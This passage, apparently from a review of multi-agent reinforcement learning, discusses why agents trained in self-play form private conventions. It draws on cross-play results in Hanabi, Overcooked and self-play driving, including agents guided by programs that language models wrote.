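Fictitious co-play scored only 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play in this kitchen. In Yokai, the high-entropy method scored 4.1 in cross-play and off-belief learning scored 2.8.

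Programs from different runs of a model have a shared starting point that networks trained from scratch lack, because every run draws on the same training text. Chirra and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised solutions. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 kitchens, yet its programs scored higher in cross-play than all the trained agents. Programs from different models also worked together, and cross-play scores stayed high in two kitchens designed for the study.

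The goal given to the models also affected the gap between self-play and cross-play. When Chirra and colleagues asked them to maximise the self-play score instead, the gap widened, most of all for the more capable models. A model that optimises better can therefore still develop private conventions if its goal is a high self-play score.

### Partners that play like people

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also paired agents with bots trained on records of human games and a bot that follows conventions published by a community of players. The table gives average scores in two-player games.

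| Method | Self-play | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with published conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, told the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
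| PPO guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High entropy led agents from different runs to learn the same way of playing, which made them almost perfectly compatible with each other. But this was not the way humans play, and high entropy did not help the agents with the human-like bots. Their score of 11.64 with these bots was below that of ordinary independent PPO, though the four ordinary runs varied too much for the difference to be clear.

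The agents in the last row trained in self-play with high entropy and an extra term that rewarded them for choosing the same actions as a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote from a description of the published conventions. They kept nearly all of the high self-play score and did best with both kinds of bot. If future partners follow a known convention, giving it to the agent works better than relying on training to find it.

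These figures cannot be compared with the board game players' scores, because Chirra and colleagues scored a game as zero when the players lost all their lives, while Hu and colleagues let them keep their points.

Fukushima and Puphal found that people had a convention gap of 26.2 percentage points in 425 games from an online platform, larger than that of agents at any level of off-belief learning. Much of the difference came from players hinting about one card to get their partner to play another. When players responded to a colour hint by playing a different card that had received no hints, the risk of failure based on the hints' literal meaning was 70%, but only 6% of these plays failed. Level-5 agents hardly ever made such plays.

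The platform's community teaches this move, so the figures apply to players who have been taught it rather than to people in general. Fukushima and Puphal also found that agents trained to imitate human games lost this habit but kept conventions that were more common. An agent that scores well with an imitation bot may therefore do less well with the people the bot imitates.

### When unfamiliar partners cause little trouble

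Some self-play agents cooperate with partners from other training runs without any of these remedies. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate drivers in Boston and then adapted it to Singapore by self-play with independent PPO. They paired agents from five seeds at 19 stages of training. At the stage with the highest success rate, agents reached their destinations 94.3% of the time, both with copies of themselves and with agents from other runs.

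Wang and colleagues credit the shared starting policy and a penalty for moving too far from it. The map probably helped too, because it gives the direction of each lane. In the reverse experiment, a policy from Singapore kept left in Boston and caused a head-on collision. After self-play on Boston's map, the cars kept right.

The agents did worse among recorded human traffic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to expect other cars to make room for them, which recorded cars never do. Part of the drop therefore reflects partners that could not react, so it is a poor measure of how the agents would do among real drivers.

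Even a detailed map doesn't determine which car should back up when two block each other. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, with rewards for staying near the centre of a lane and pointing along it. These rewards leave little room for arbitrary choices in normal traffic. But when an agent pulled out to overtake in another simulator and met one of that simulator's own cars, both braked and neither gave way. Such standoffs, along with tight turns in which the agent stopped, blocked it in 17% of test scenarios.

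In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) argue that independent PPO can cope with unfamiliar teammates even without a shared starting policy. In their task, two observers search for moving targets and two drones catch them. With a teammate trained by a different algorithm, independent PPO averaged 129, about the same as the 125 it scored with its own partners. Agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners averaged 175 with the unfamiliar teammate.

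LeRoy and Kolb treat the two methods as equivalent because the difference was not statistically significant, but the standard deviations were above 150. If these describe variation between episodes, detecting a real difference of 45 points with 80% probability would take more than 200 episodes per method. The test was also mild because it replaced only one policy per episode. The evidence that independent PPO kept its own score is stronger than the evidence that varied partners bring no benefit.

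They suggest that independent PPO avoids private conventions because its partners keep changing as they learn. Partners in four-player Hanabi also kept learning, yet cross-play there fell to 0.31, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The task may also matter, because a drone can use a target that an observer has found no matter which algorithm trained the observer, whereas a Hanabi hint is worth much more if both players attach the same extra meaning to it.

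Arbitrary conventions are likewise less of a problem when an agent can see what its partner is doing and still has time to adjust. Sekaran and Sen's block pushers could correct for a partner's push at the next step. Players in the lever game choose once and simultaneously, so they cannot adjust to each other.

To test whether a feature of the training setup makes agents compatible, a designer can remove it, train several new runs and recompute the cross-play matrix. For the driving agents, this would mean training some runs without the shared imitation policy and others on a map without lane directions. If cross-play scores stay high without the shared policy but fall without lane directions, the agents' compatibility depends on the map, and they may not coordinate well in a place without lane directions, such as a car park.
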